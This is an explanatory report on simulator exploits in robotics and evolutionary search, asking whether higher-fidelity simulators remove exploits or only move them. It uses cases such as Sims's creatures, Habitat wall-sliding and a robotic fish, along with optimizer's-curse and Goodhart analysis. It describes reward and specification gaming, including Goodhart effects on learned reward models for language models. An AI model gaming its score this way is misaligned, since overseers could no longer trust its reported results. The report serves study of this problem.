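# Does a more accurate simulator stop optimizers from exploiting it, or only move the exploits?

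## What simulators get wrong and what counts as an exploit

A simulator is a program that predicts what a body, a robot or a design would do, and people use it to score things they have not built. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for high scores, such as an evolutionary algorithm or reinforcement learning. A candidate is anything the simulator scores, such as a controller, a body shape or a piece of code. People use optimizers with simulators because a computer can try thousands of candidates in the time an engineer needs to build one. But every simulator has errors, and a candidate can score well because of them. Researchers have known this for more than thirty years, but they still disagree on whether a more accurate simulator prevents it or only changes which errors optimizers exploit.

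The best-known early case is Karl Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), a computer-graphics project that bred populations of several hundred simulated animals to swim, walk, jump or follow a light. Sims designed none of the animals. A genetic description specified each animal's body and controller. The body was a set of rigid boxes linked by joints, and the controller was a network of small computing units that read joint angles, touch and light and set the force at each joint. Mutation and mating changed body and controller together, so the search could alter nearly everything except the physics.

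Sims's physics program calculated the forces on every box, and from them the accelerations. An integrator then advanced the motion by a small time step. Integrators always make some error, because forces change during the step. Euler's method, the crudest, treats them as constant. Sims used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg integrator, which samples the accelerations at several points within the step, uses one extra sample to estimate its error, and adjusts the step length accordingly. It usually took one to five steps for each frame of 1/30 second, or roughly 7 to 33 milliseconds per step, and the program shortened a step if two bodies would otherwise have overlapped too far. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such stories that Sims co-authored, recounts that an earlier version used Euler's method and some creatures gained free energy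 from it by twitching.

Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, including rounding errors. He considered this a low-effort way to debug a physics program, though perhaps not the most practical one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives almost the same warning about reinforcement learning, that a powerful optimizer will exploit even the tiniest inaccuracy to get an artificially high score.

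### How a search uses the score

An evolutionary algorithm needs only a number from the simulator for each candidate, called its fitness. Sims's program tested every creature in a population, kept the best, and copied, combined and randomly mutated their genes to make the next generation. A typical population held 300 creatures, the top fifth survived, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations. For swimming, fitness was mainly speed over a trial of about ten simulated seconds. A long run simulated about twenty thousand creatures, and Sims inspected only the most successful.

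Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single policy, a controller that maps what a robot senses to what it does. The training program runs the policy many times, adds up the reward, and changes the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. In an example from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a home robot earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. When training happens in simulation, the simulator determines every term of that sum.

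Neither procedure has any information about how a candidate came by its score. A meter gained by paddling and a meter gained from a rounding error count the same. The point is easy to put in symbols. Wong, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators*, define the sim-to-real gap of a policy as its score in simulation minus its score in reality. Write S for the simulated score, R for the real one and G for the gap, and the definition rearranges to

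S = R + G.

The optimizer increases S. A better walker raises R, and a walker that exploits the simulator's mistakes raises G. A search that keeps the walker with the highest S out of thousands will favor both.

An artifact is simulated behavior that comes from the simulator's error rather than from the physics it models. "Exploit" on its own means a candidate whose high score depends on an artifact. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an unusually stark example. Its simulators were neural networks fitted to 10,000 rows of recorded walking that contained no falls. Policies trained inside these networks fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes when run there, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes run outside the networks.

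A positive gap can occur without an exploit. If the simulator slightly overestimates every walker's speed, even a walker that exploits nothing may be slower on a real floor. The test for an exploit is whether the high score disappears when the artifact is removed.

### Four sources of error

Simulators go wrong in several separate ways. *Sources of Uncertainty and Error* (National Research Council, 2012) traces one simulation, of an aluminum rod striking an aluminum plate, through all the choices an analyst has to make, each of which can introduce error. The choices that matter for exploits are those about the equations, the numerical method, the parameters and the code.

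Developers often use equations they know are wrong because they are simpler. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most robot simulators treat limbs as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate under load. Few model the battery, so a simulated robot keeps its full strength when a real one would lose voltage and torque. Developers discover other omissions only when a search finds them. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch ran an evolutionary search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that physicists had vetted. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space, because the model gave that arrangement a very low energy and had no rule against it.

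Even when a simulator's equations are right, numerical approximation is a problem because a computer has to divide continuous motion into steps. In a project on soft robots by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells, and the steps were then so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected the overlap by pushing the cells upward, which made the bodies vibrate and drift swiftly across the floor. Because step length depended on body size, evolution could in effect reduce the simulation's accuracy by producing smaller bodies. Cheney's group raised the minimum body size, increased the damping at the ground and changed the rule for the step length.

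Coarse time steps do not always help the optimizer, though. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine (the part of a simulator that computes motion and contact) and time steps of 0.05 seconds. Some of their creatures moved so violently that numerical errors accumulated and the body parts flew apart. They added checks to detect and abort such runs, and reported that every engine they had used was unstable in some situation.

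Badly measured parameters can make a simulation inaccurate even if it has the right equations and solves them well. The National Research Council gives the example of a British climate model that, at its usual settings, predicted 3.4 degrees of warming after 15 years of doubled carbon dioxide. Researchers then varied six settings for clouds and precipitation, giving each three values that experts thought plausible, and also varied the starting conditions. The predictions spread widely across 2,578 runs. In a robot simulation, the corresponding parameters are masses, inertias and friction coefficients, which are hard to measure and can change over time. A policy trained on a simulated floor with too much grip may learn a stride that slips on the real floor.

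Another source of error is faulty code, which the council calls "the rule, not the exception" in programs of any complexity. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cables that stop aircraft on a carrier deck, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Lehman and colleagues explain that the software applied so much force that the number overflowed the computer's storage and rolled over to zero, so the simulator calculated no stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable or the pilot.

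A simulator bug can also lower a candidate's score. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which robot arms put objects into containers. A policy would lower a can into a basket and let go, and the can would shoot out, in one case at 22 meters per second. This happened because the physics engine, PhysX, treats triangles below a fixed size as degenerate when it computes the distance between two shapes, and small pieces of the thin basket wall fall below that threshold. The engine then reports an overlap of about two centimeters where the can and wall do not touch, and removes all of it in a single step. With a much smaller threshold, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 trials on the affected tasks, up from 89. The flying can is an artifact but not an exploit, because it makes G smaller. Aljalbout and colleagues define their "performance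 gap" as an absolute difference, which would not show whether the simulator scored a policy too high or too low, a distinction needed to identify exploits.

Fidelity is how closely a simulator's equations, numerical accuracy, parameters and code together match reality. "Higher fidelity" can mean an improvement in any one of these, and improving the wrong one may do nothing. When Zhou and colleagues set the can down in 300 slightly different poses, PhysX threw it out of the basket in 91 percent of them. Giving the engine's solver more iterations, the obvious way to use more computing time to improve accuracy, left the figure at 90 percent and nearly doubled the speed at which the can left the basket.

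Improving a simulator in one respect can make it worse in another. The National Research Council points out that a model that represents finer scales directly usually introduces new parameters, which are often poorly known, and that the uncertainty they add might outweigh the benefit of the fuller physics.

### When the objective is at fault

Some absurd winning designs don't rely on any of these errors. When Sims first tried to evolve walkers, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for clever limbs or snake-like motions. According to Lehman and colleagues, he got tall, rigid towers that fell over, turning their initial height into speed, and some somersaulted to keep moving. A tower of real blocks would also topple and score about as well, so G is close to zero and a more accurate simulator wouldn't prevent the behavior. Sims had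 to change the test. He let each creature collapse without friction or muscle force, and began measuring once its center of mass stopped sinking.

The tower exploits the objective, the rule that turns behavior into a score. Such exploits are at least as common as exploits of the simulator. Taylor and Massey scored swimmers by how far their center of mass moved. Some gave one push and coasted to a halt. Others started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted the center of mass without any swimming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the red block over instead of stacking it.

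Researchers differ on whether to separate simulator bugs from badly specified tasks. Krakovna and colleagues treat a simulator bug as one more way to misspecify a task, because the designer has made a false assumption about the world the task takes place in. Dharna and colleagues separate faults of the objective from weaknesses of the environment, but partly by how the researchers repaired them. In one of their cases, agents in the video game StarCraft II learned to run off the edge of the area where they had control, and a competent scripted player built into the game then took over and won for them. The researchers changed the boundary, so the case counts as a weakness of the environment. If they had penalized the agents for leaving instead, it would have counted as a fault of the objective.

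That criterion is too loose for a question about accuracy. A better one, based on the gap between simulation and reality, is what the candidate would score in the real world under the same rule. If the score would be about the same, the objective is at fault. The answer is not always known. Dharna and colleagues list a simulated humanoid among the environment cases because it moved forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. Nothing they describe breaks a physical law, and only a trial on a real machine would show whether the movement was an artifact.

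### What can happen when fidelity rises

When someone finds an exploit, improves the simulator and reruns the search, the exploit may disappear and the best new candidates may depend on no artifact. Something like this happened with Sims's jumpers. Some of them knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims patched this and similar faults, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that broke no physical law.

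The exploit may instead survive in a weaker form that raises the score less or that fewer searches find. A shorter time step, for example, tends to shrink an integration error without eliminating it. That may be enough to keep the search from selecting the exploit. Since the search ranks candidates by R + G, an exploit with a small G loses to any non-exploiting candidate whose R is sufficiently higher.

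After one error is fixed, the optimizer may exploit another that improves its score just as much. The physicists working with Punch patched their carbon model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same point. The next search again found solutions with excellent low energies, but they violated a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

The remaining possibility is that what is left is a fault of the objective. A perfect simulator would still be full of falling towers.

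Only a new search in the improved simulator can show whether exploits have been removed or have just moved. If an old exploit scores badly there, that exploit no longer works, but an optimizer might still find another error that nobody has noticed. Zhou and colleagues tested existing policies in their corrected engine but trained none in it. Their success rates therefore show that the false contacts have nearly vanished, but not what an optimizer would find in the corrected engine.

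There are four positions on what usually happens when a simulator becomes more accurate. The first is that greater accuracy removes exploits, and the second is that exploits only move to whatever error remains. The third is that simulators should model less, so that candidates can rely only on the few features the simulator gets right. The fourth is that imperfect simulators that take little compute are valuable because they turn up new behaviors, some of which work in reality.

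## Why search ends up where a simulator was never tested

All four positions start from the fact that the highest simulated score among the candidates tends to be too high, even if the simulator is right on average. A little algebra gives the size of the overestimate.

As before, a candidate's simulated score S is its real score R plus the simulator's error G. Suppose R and G are independent and each follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution with mean zero, with standard deviation t for R and s for G. Then S is also normal, with standard deviation √(t² + s²).

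Let M be the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral for it, which in this case reduces to

M = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. M is about 1.54 for ten draws and 3.24 for 1,000. The best of N candidates therefore has an expected simulated score of M√(t² + s²). On average R and G contribute to a high score in proportion to their variances, t² and s², so for the winner

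expected real score = M t² / √(t² + s²)

expected overestimate = M s² / √(t² + s²).

With 1,000 candidates and t = s = 1, the winner's real score is 2.29 on average and the overestimate is also 2.29. Half of what the simulator reports is error, although its errors average zero over all the candidates. If the developers halve s, the real score rises to 2.90 and the overestimate falls to 0.72. On these assumptions accuracy helps twice, since the search finds a better candidate and its score is closer to the truth. More searching also finds better candidates, but the overestimate grows in proportion. (A more accurate simulator usually takes longer to run, so N may have to fall along with s.)

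### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this overestimate in business decisions. In the paper's simplest case, someone chooses among three options that are all worth zero, using estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average but gets zero.

The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one then often wins on merit. Smith and Winkler first reported that it shrinks quickly, but their simulation contained a mistake. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives larger figures. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. When they are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05, so the chosen option is still overestimated on average even though the chooser picks the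 best option 92 percent of the time.

Multiplying the winning score by t²/(t² + s²), the fraction that is real on average, corrects the forecast but doesn't change which candidate is chosen, because applying the same discount to every candidate leaves the ranking unchanged.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, found the same bias in robot training. They used domain randomization, which means training a policy under many randomly varied simulator parameters so that its success cannot depend on one setting. Write θ for the numbers that define a policy, ξ for physical parameters such as mass and friction, J(θ, ξ) for the policy's score under those parameters, and Ĵₙ(θ) for its average score over n random settings. Muratore and colleagues prove that

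E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0,

where both maxima run over all policies. In the first term the optimizer chooses a policy after the n settings are known and can fit it to their peculiarities. In the second it has to choose one policy for all possible settings. The difference is never negative, even if the errors in the parameters are unbiased, and on average it does not increase as n grows.

More random settings therefore reduce the bias, but the proof assumes the real robot is one more draw from the same distribution. If every setting uses the same wrong equation, adding settings only brings the average closer to the wrong answer.

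### Rare large errors

Under a normal distribution, errors many times larger than s almost never happen, but many of the bugs in the previous section don't fit this pattern. For example, Feldt's aircraft simulator worked correctly until the force overflowed, and then it calculated zero stress.

Suppose one candidate in 100 triggers a bug that adds 10 to its score. About ten of the 1,000 candidates will trigger it, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000. The best candidate without the bug scores around 4.6 when s = 1 and 3.6 when s = 0.5. An average candidate with the bug scores 10, so a candidate with the bug wins at either level of accuracy.

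The winner is now in effect the best of ten candidates instead of the best of 1,000. Its real score averages about 1.1 with s = 1, down from 2.29 without the bug, and about 1.4 with s = 0.5, down from 2.90. To get back to 2.29 in the less accurate simulator, the search would need about 100,000 candidates, so that 1,000 of them had the bug. Discounting the score doesn't help much either, because the winner scores about 12.2 when s = 1, and half of that is still more than five times its real score.

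Better accuracy elsewhere can make it easier for a candidate with a bug to get the top score. When s = 1, the bug's bonus has to be about 2.4 before the best candidate with the bug outscores the best one without it, on average. When s = 0.5, a bonus of 1.9 is enough, because luck no longer raises the scores of ordinary candidates as much.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this bug. If engineers built 20 candidates chosen at random and compared each one with its simulation, they would have an 82 percent chance of never seeing it. They might correctly report that the simulator was accurate on everything they had tried, but the optimizer would still find the bug almost every time.

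*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the learned scores that developers use to train language models, but two of its theorems apply to any score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. The theorems describe what happens when only candidates scoring above a threshold are kept and the threshold rises without limit. If the errors are light-tailed, as normal errors are, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the remaining candidates also rises without limit. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, the expected true value of the remaining candidates falls back to the average of all candidates, even though their scores keep rising.

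El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that selecting the top-scoring candidates can be worse than useless. When errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than true quality does, score and quality are negatively correlated among those candidates. For thick-tailed errors, they suggest that if score and quality have a correlation of ρ over all candidates, keeping less than a fraction √(ρ⁻² − 1) of them can be counterproductive. By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 justifies keeping only the top 14 percent. Keeping the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995, and picking one candidate in 1,000 requires 0.9999995. With normally distributed errors, one can keep a much smaller fraction at the same correlation.

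In a search of practical size, a bug with a fixed bonus of 10 does much the same damage as a heavy-tailed error. A large enough search eventually recovers from the bug because a fixed bonus isn't heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense.

These results mostly assume that error is independent of quality, which is often false in a simulator. Sims's twitching creatures gained free energy from a motion that probably wouldn't move a real animal forward, so the same behavior raised G and lowered R. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption. In one of its examples, worse candidates tend to have larger errors, and choosing the highest score minimizes true quality. Lighter tails increase the damage in that example, so thin-tailed errors are not always safe.

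A theorem in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a guarantee for every policy, but it requires a bound on the simulator's largest error in the reward and in the predicted next state, over all states and actions. For a robot with continuous motion, no set of experiments could establish such a bound directly.

### What engineers mean by a validated simulator

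Engineers check simulators in two ways, verification and validation. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) defines verification as determining whether a program correctly implements and solves its developer's model, usually by comparing its output with exact or highly accurate solutions. This can expose coarse time steps, rounding errors and programming mistakes, but a program can pass while solving the wrong equations. Validation compares the program's predictions with experiments. Verification is best done first, because errors in the equations and errors in the solution can cancel and make a bad simulator look valid.

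Oberkampf and colleagues write that both kinds of checking can assess accuracy only for "the specific cases tested", and that nobody can prove a complex program free of errors. They therefore call the conditions under which experiments have shown satisfactory agreement the validation domain. This report uses "validated region" to mean the range of motions or designs over which someone has checked a simulator against measurements. The simulator may still be right outside that region, but nobody has shown that it is.

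A simulator can still produce results for conditions where it was never tested. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) distinguishes the domain of validation from the model's limits, the wider range within which the software produces results. It notes that people can use a model to extrapolate outside the domain of validation as long as they stay within its limits. An engineer does this deliberately, whereas an optimizer does it whenever the score is higher.

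Oberkampf and colleagues compare the region where a simulator has been validated with the region where the engineer needs predictions. They say that in most engineering design, the validated region completely covers the region where predictions are needed. The two overlap only partly for the crash response of a new car structure or a probe entering another planet's atmosphere, and they don't overlap at all for many high-consequence systems. This comparison assumes the engineer knows beforehand which conditions matter. With an optimizer, the predictions that matter are those about the winning design, and the search determines whether that design falls inside the validated region. For example, a team could validate a simulator thoroughly for ordinary walking, and the search could then select a design that hops.

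The selection formula explains why the winner often lies outside the validated region. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 candidates fall inside the region, where s is 0.5, and 100 fall outside it, where s is 3. Real scores have the same distribution in both groups, with t = 1. The best simulated score averages about 3.6 inside and about 7.9 outside, so the winner almost always comes from outside. Its real score averages 0.8, while the candidate with the best simulated score inside would have averaged 2.9. This happens even though the simulator has no bug and its errors outside the region are as often negative as positive, because the search discards candidates with negative errors.

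Researchers have fitted statistical models to the employment records of refugees, used the models to choose a city for each new arrival, and then used models again to estimate how many more would find work. Published estimates of the gain ranged from 22 to 75 percent. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tested the usual method on an artificial dataset that closely resembled the real one, except that no way of assigning people could beat assigning them at random. The method reported gains of around 60 percent.

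A model can be accurate and well calibrated on past placements and still produce this result. The optimizer changes who goes where, and errors that were small on the old placements can be large on the new ones. Choosing placements with one half of the data and evaluating them with a model fitted to the other half did not reliably remove the bias. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported benefits from policies of this general kind, and all but two relied on a model to estimate those benefits.

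A policy can still be useful when its estimated benefit is inflated. After Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the refugee researchers, one of the teams made new estimates that did not depend on a predictive model, and these established gains. In the terms used here, G was large but R was also positive.

### A robotic fish

*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (Maloney, Ramchandani et al., 2026) describes a clear physical example, a soft robotic fish from ETH Zurich. One motor pulls a pair of tendons that bend its thin plastic tail. The group used reinforcement learning to train a policy to swim to a target in MuJoCo, a fast physics engine. Other researchers have trained swimmers in full fluid dynamics simulations, but those take far more computing per step, and reinforcement learning needs millions of steps.

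MuJoCo's fluid model is stateless, meaning that the force on the fish depends only on how fast each part is moving at that instant. There is no wake. If the tail swings with amplitude A at frequency f, its peak speed is

v = 2πfA,

and the model makes thrust proportional to v². A tail that swings through 20 degrees once a second and one that swings through 2 degrees ten times a second therefore get the same thrust. A real fish gets its thrust from vortices, using large, visible strokes.

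Maloney and colleagues first measured the tail's stiffness by driving it in air, so that water could not affect the result. They then fitted fifteen fluid coefficients, five each for the head and body, the tail, and the fin, to recordings of the real fish swimming with tail beats between 1 and 4 Hz (cycles per second). Because the model has no vortices, fitting inflated the fin's coefficients, which made up for the missing thrust. The fin's angular drag came out at 18.3, compared with 0.8 for the head and body. Some earlier fits, made before the group had set the masses from the design drawings, produced a simulated fish that swam backward instead of forward.

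Such tuning can make a wrong model agree with the data inside the fitted range. Oberkampf and colleagues warn that calibration against existing experiments does not fully assess how uncertain a model's predictions are elsewhere.

When the policy could command the motor angle directly, it settled on a small, fast flutter. Maloney and colleagues explain that a cap on motor speed doesn't prevent this, since the policy can reach the permitted speed with a smaller amplitude and a higher frequency. They similarly argue that filtering the commands to weaken rapid changes pushes the policy toward still higher frequencies. They also varied the fluid coefficients randomly in training, but this wouldn't remove the incentive to flutter, because thrust depends only on speed in every variation.

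They solved this by putting a trajectory generator between the policy and the motor. The policy sets six numbers (a frequency, a central angle and four that shape the stroke), and the generator turns them into a smooth rhythm. They capped the generator's frequency at 4 Hz in training to match the recordings, so a large thrust requires a large stroke. To compare the methods, they calculated how much of the power in the tail's velocity lay below 4 Hz.

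| Tail motion | Share of velocity power below 4 Hz |
|---|---|
| Recordings used to fit the fluid model | 92% |
| Simulation, policy commands the motor directly | 44% |
| Simulation, commands filtered, swimming forward | 93% |
| Simulation, commands filtered, gait reversed | 68% |
| Simulation, frequency-limited generator | 97% |
| Real fish in the pool, frequency-limited generator | 62% |

Despite the argument against the filter, it kept the tail in the measured range for the 40 episodes in which the fish swam forward. It failed mainly in the 14 in which the gait reversed. The generator isn't a perfect barrier either, because its signal includes a component at twice the chosen frequency. A command near the ceiling would therefore put some of the motion above 4 Hz.

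Maloney and colleagues then ran the policy on the real fish, without retraining, in an outdoor pool of about 5.5 by 2.7 meters. The fish came within 5 centimeters of 11 of 22 fixed targets, and within 20 centimeters of 13. In eight more trials they disturbed it, for instance by prodding it with a stick or stirring the water, and it came within 5 centimeters five times and within 20 centimeters seven times. It reached some targets almost directly behind it, although training had covered only 120 degrees to either side. It missed all four targets between 90 and 120 degrees because it could not turn tightly enough. Only one of ten attempts to follow a figure of eight produced two clean loops. The group placed the targets by hand, so these counts don't give a general success rate.

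The policy did this despite very large errors in the simulator. The simulated motor was nearly rigid and instantaneous, but the group later found the real one was weak, heavy and about 14 milliseconds late. They had also set the generator's scales wrong on the real fish, with amplitudes 2.7 times too small and a frequency ceiling of 6 Hz instead of 4. The size of an error is evidently a poor predictor of the harm it does. An error does harm if the optimizer has come to depend on it, but a policy that keeps correcting its course toward a target can tolerate many other errors.

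Maloney and colleagues attribute the success to the generator, which they say kept the policy where the fluid model was valid. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the pool results. On the real fish, only 62 percent of the velocity power was below 4 Hz. That figure is a lower bound because the motor's sensor sampled irregularly, and correcting for the wrong ceiling raises it to 77 percent, but the team can't account for the rest. A good part of the fish's effort was apparently outside the validated region, yet it still swam to many of its targets. The team also trained the three simulated policies with different fluid fits and motor models, so the table is not a controlled comparison.

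The researchers never ran the unconstrained policy on the real fish. They expected the flutter to fail but say they can't know, because they had no measurements at those frequencies to check the thrust against. They propose training both kinds of policy with the same models, then running them on the fish. If the flutter got nowhere in the pool, it would be an exploit. If it worked, training in the simulator would have produced a way of swimming that the simulator's builders had deliberately ruled out.

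## The case that better simulation removes exploits

People who hold the first position use exploits to find errors in the simulator. If a policy scores well by twitching or by overflowing a number, its developers can measure the real system, correct the simulator and run the search again. Sims debugged his physics program this way, and Zhou and colleagues nearly eliminated the flying cans by changing one threshold in PhysX. On this view, a simulator has a limited number of errors large enough to matter, and engineers can fix them one by one.

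### Sliding along walls

An early and well-measured example is *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019), which studied indoor navigation using Habitat, a simulator in which a virtual robot moves through 3D scans of real buildings. The robot has a camera and must stop within 20 centimeters of a given point. It can move forward 25 centimeters, turn 30 degrees or stop. By 2019, policies trained with enough computing power completed this task with almost perfect efficiency.

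Some of that efficiency came from a collision rule. When the virtual robot drove into a wall, Habitat slid it along the wall instead of stopping it. Many simulators and video games do the same because it makes movement smooth for human players. Under SPL (success weighted by path length), the usual measure for this task, a successful route scores higher the closer it is to the shortest possible length. Habitat measured each move as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through a wall, so some routes came out shorter than the shortest legal one. The real robot, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, has bump sensors that stop it on contact.

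Kadian and colleagues scanned a lab room with cardboard obstacles and ran nine policies both in the room and in its virtual copy, with the 405 real runs taking about 40 hours. They calculated the correlation between the nine simulated scores and the nine real ones. A correlation of 1 means real scores rise in a straight line with simulated scores, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

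With the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success rate. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. Nine of the 36 pairs of policies changed order between simulation and reality when ranked by SPL.

The group then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random noise in the robot's movements. Turning sliding off and leaving the noise at zero worked best. The correlation rose to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success, and only five pairs changed order. Turning sliding off and adding noise both seemed to make the simulator more realistic, but only the first made it a better guide. The noise result is surprising because other researchers had derived the noise from measurements of LoCoBot, and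 real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that the noise model did not match their conditions.

These correlations are probably somewhat too high. The group picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies and the same rooms that produced the reported result, so the optimizer's curse applies to their tuning too.

They also changed the settings only for testing, without retraining the policies. But six of the nine policies had trained without sliding from the start, which allows a rough comparison. The table averages the SPL scores that Kadian and colleagues give for each policy. The last two columns are for a large set of scanned homes, offices and other buildings.

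| Policies | Real lab | Virtual lab, sliding on | Virtual lab, sliding off | Scanned buildings, sliding on | Scanned buildings, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Six trained without sliding | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

With sliding on, the virtual lab overestimated the performance of policies trained with sliding by 0.16 and that of the others by 0.08. In the scanned buildings, turning sliding off lowered the scores of policies trained with sliding by 44 percent and those of the others by 28 percent. The policies trained with sliding had evidently come to depend on it.

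The first column supports the position less. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, yet the three policies trained with sliding did slightly better on average in the real lab than the six trained without it. The two groups also trained with different amounts of noise, and there were only nine policies, so this doesn't show that sliding was harmless. Removing an exploit lowers G, but that alone doesn't guarantee a higher R.

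Some of the same researchers kept the correction in later work. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) describes experiments with sliding turned off so that the robot could not cheat. According to *Out of the Box* (2021), robots trained with sliding tended to get stuck when they tried to slide in the real world.

Simulators for robot arms now predict real results well on some tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated picking tests and 752 real ones. That figure covers only existing policies, not policies that a new search might find.

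### Measuring the motors

Kadian's group could turn off sliding with a setting, but most simulator errors can't be fixed that way, and developers have to measure the real machine to find out what the simulator should do. In walking robots, much of the error is in how the simulator models the motors. A policy outputs a target joint position, but the resulting torque depends on gears, friction, delays and the motor's own software.

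*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced the equations for all this with a neural network in a simulator of ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. The network learns from real data which torque each motor command produces (*Reinforcement Learning Applications*, 2019). The simulator used ordinary rigid-body physics for limbs and contacts and ran the network for each of the 12 joints. Even though the networks took up half of the computing, the simulator ran nearly 500,000 steps per second, about a thousand times faster than real time. The group ran the resulting policies on the real ANYmal, including one that gets the robot back on its feet after a fall.

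A learned motor model also has a validated region, the range of motions in its training data, and a search can leave that region. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) object that the method needs torque measurements that many robots can't supply, and that a network may hide what is going on inside the motor. They preferred system identification, which keeps an ordinary physical model and fits its unknown numbers to recordings.

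They first trained a running policy for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, in a simulator with default motor values, then tried it on the real robot. The real motors produced less torque than expected, the legs swung too slowly and the joints overshot. The group recorded these runs and used an evolutionary algorithm to fit eight numbers: the friction of the hips, the friction of the knees, and six limits on torque and speed.

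For each candidate set of parameter values, the simulator repeated the recorded command sequences, and the algorithm compared the simulated joint positions, speeds and commands with the real ones. It compared their overall distributions because small errors accumulate and soon drive two runs apart, even when the model is nearly right. After about a thousand candidates, the estimated knee friction was more than twenty times the hip friction. This fits Spot's design, since the knees work through an extra screw mechanism.

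A policy retrained with these numbers ran at 5.2 meters per second on the real Spot, compared with 3.8 for the earlier policy and 1.6 for Spot's standard controller. Gaits in which all four feet leave the ground, which had previously failed on the real robot, now worked. Miller and colleagues found one round of fitting sufficient. They also made small changes to the reward when they retrained, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the simulator.

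This procedure partly addresses the worry that a search will settle on motions for which nobody has tested the simulator. The recordings came from a policy that a search had already produced, so the group measured Spot making the kinds of motions the optimizer favored and didn't have to guess which ones would matter. The new policy then ran faster than the 4 meters per second in the recordings, and the fitted model was still good enough.

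Wong and colleagues cite a similar case with robot arms, an assembly task in which no policy succeeded on the real robot until the developers improved how the simulator modeled the timing of movements. The success rate then rose to 50 percent.

### Detailed bodies and real water

A more direct test is to train the same behavior in a crude simulator and a detailed one, then compare the results on a real robot. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (Labiosa, Wang et al., 2024) did this for small humanoid robots that play soccer. The crude simulator, AbstractSim, represents a robot as a rectangle without legs or joints and moves the ball by simple rules. The detailed one, SimRobot, uses a physics engine to simulate the robot's whole body.

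The group trained a policy for scoring from close range in each simulator. They tested both policies against a goalkeeper, and then against a goalkeeper and a defender.

| Trained in | Real, goalkeeper only | Real, with defender | Simulated, goalkeeper only | Simulated, with defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbstractSim | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 77 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| SimRobot | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 62 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

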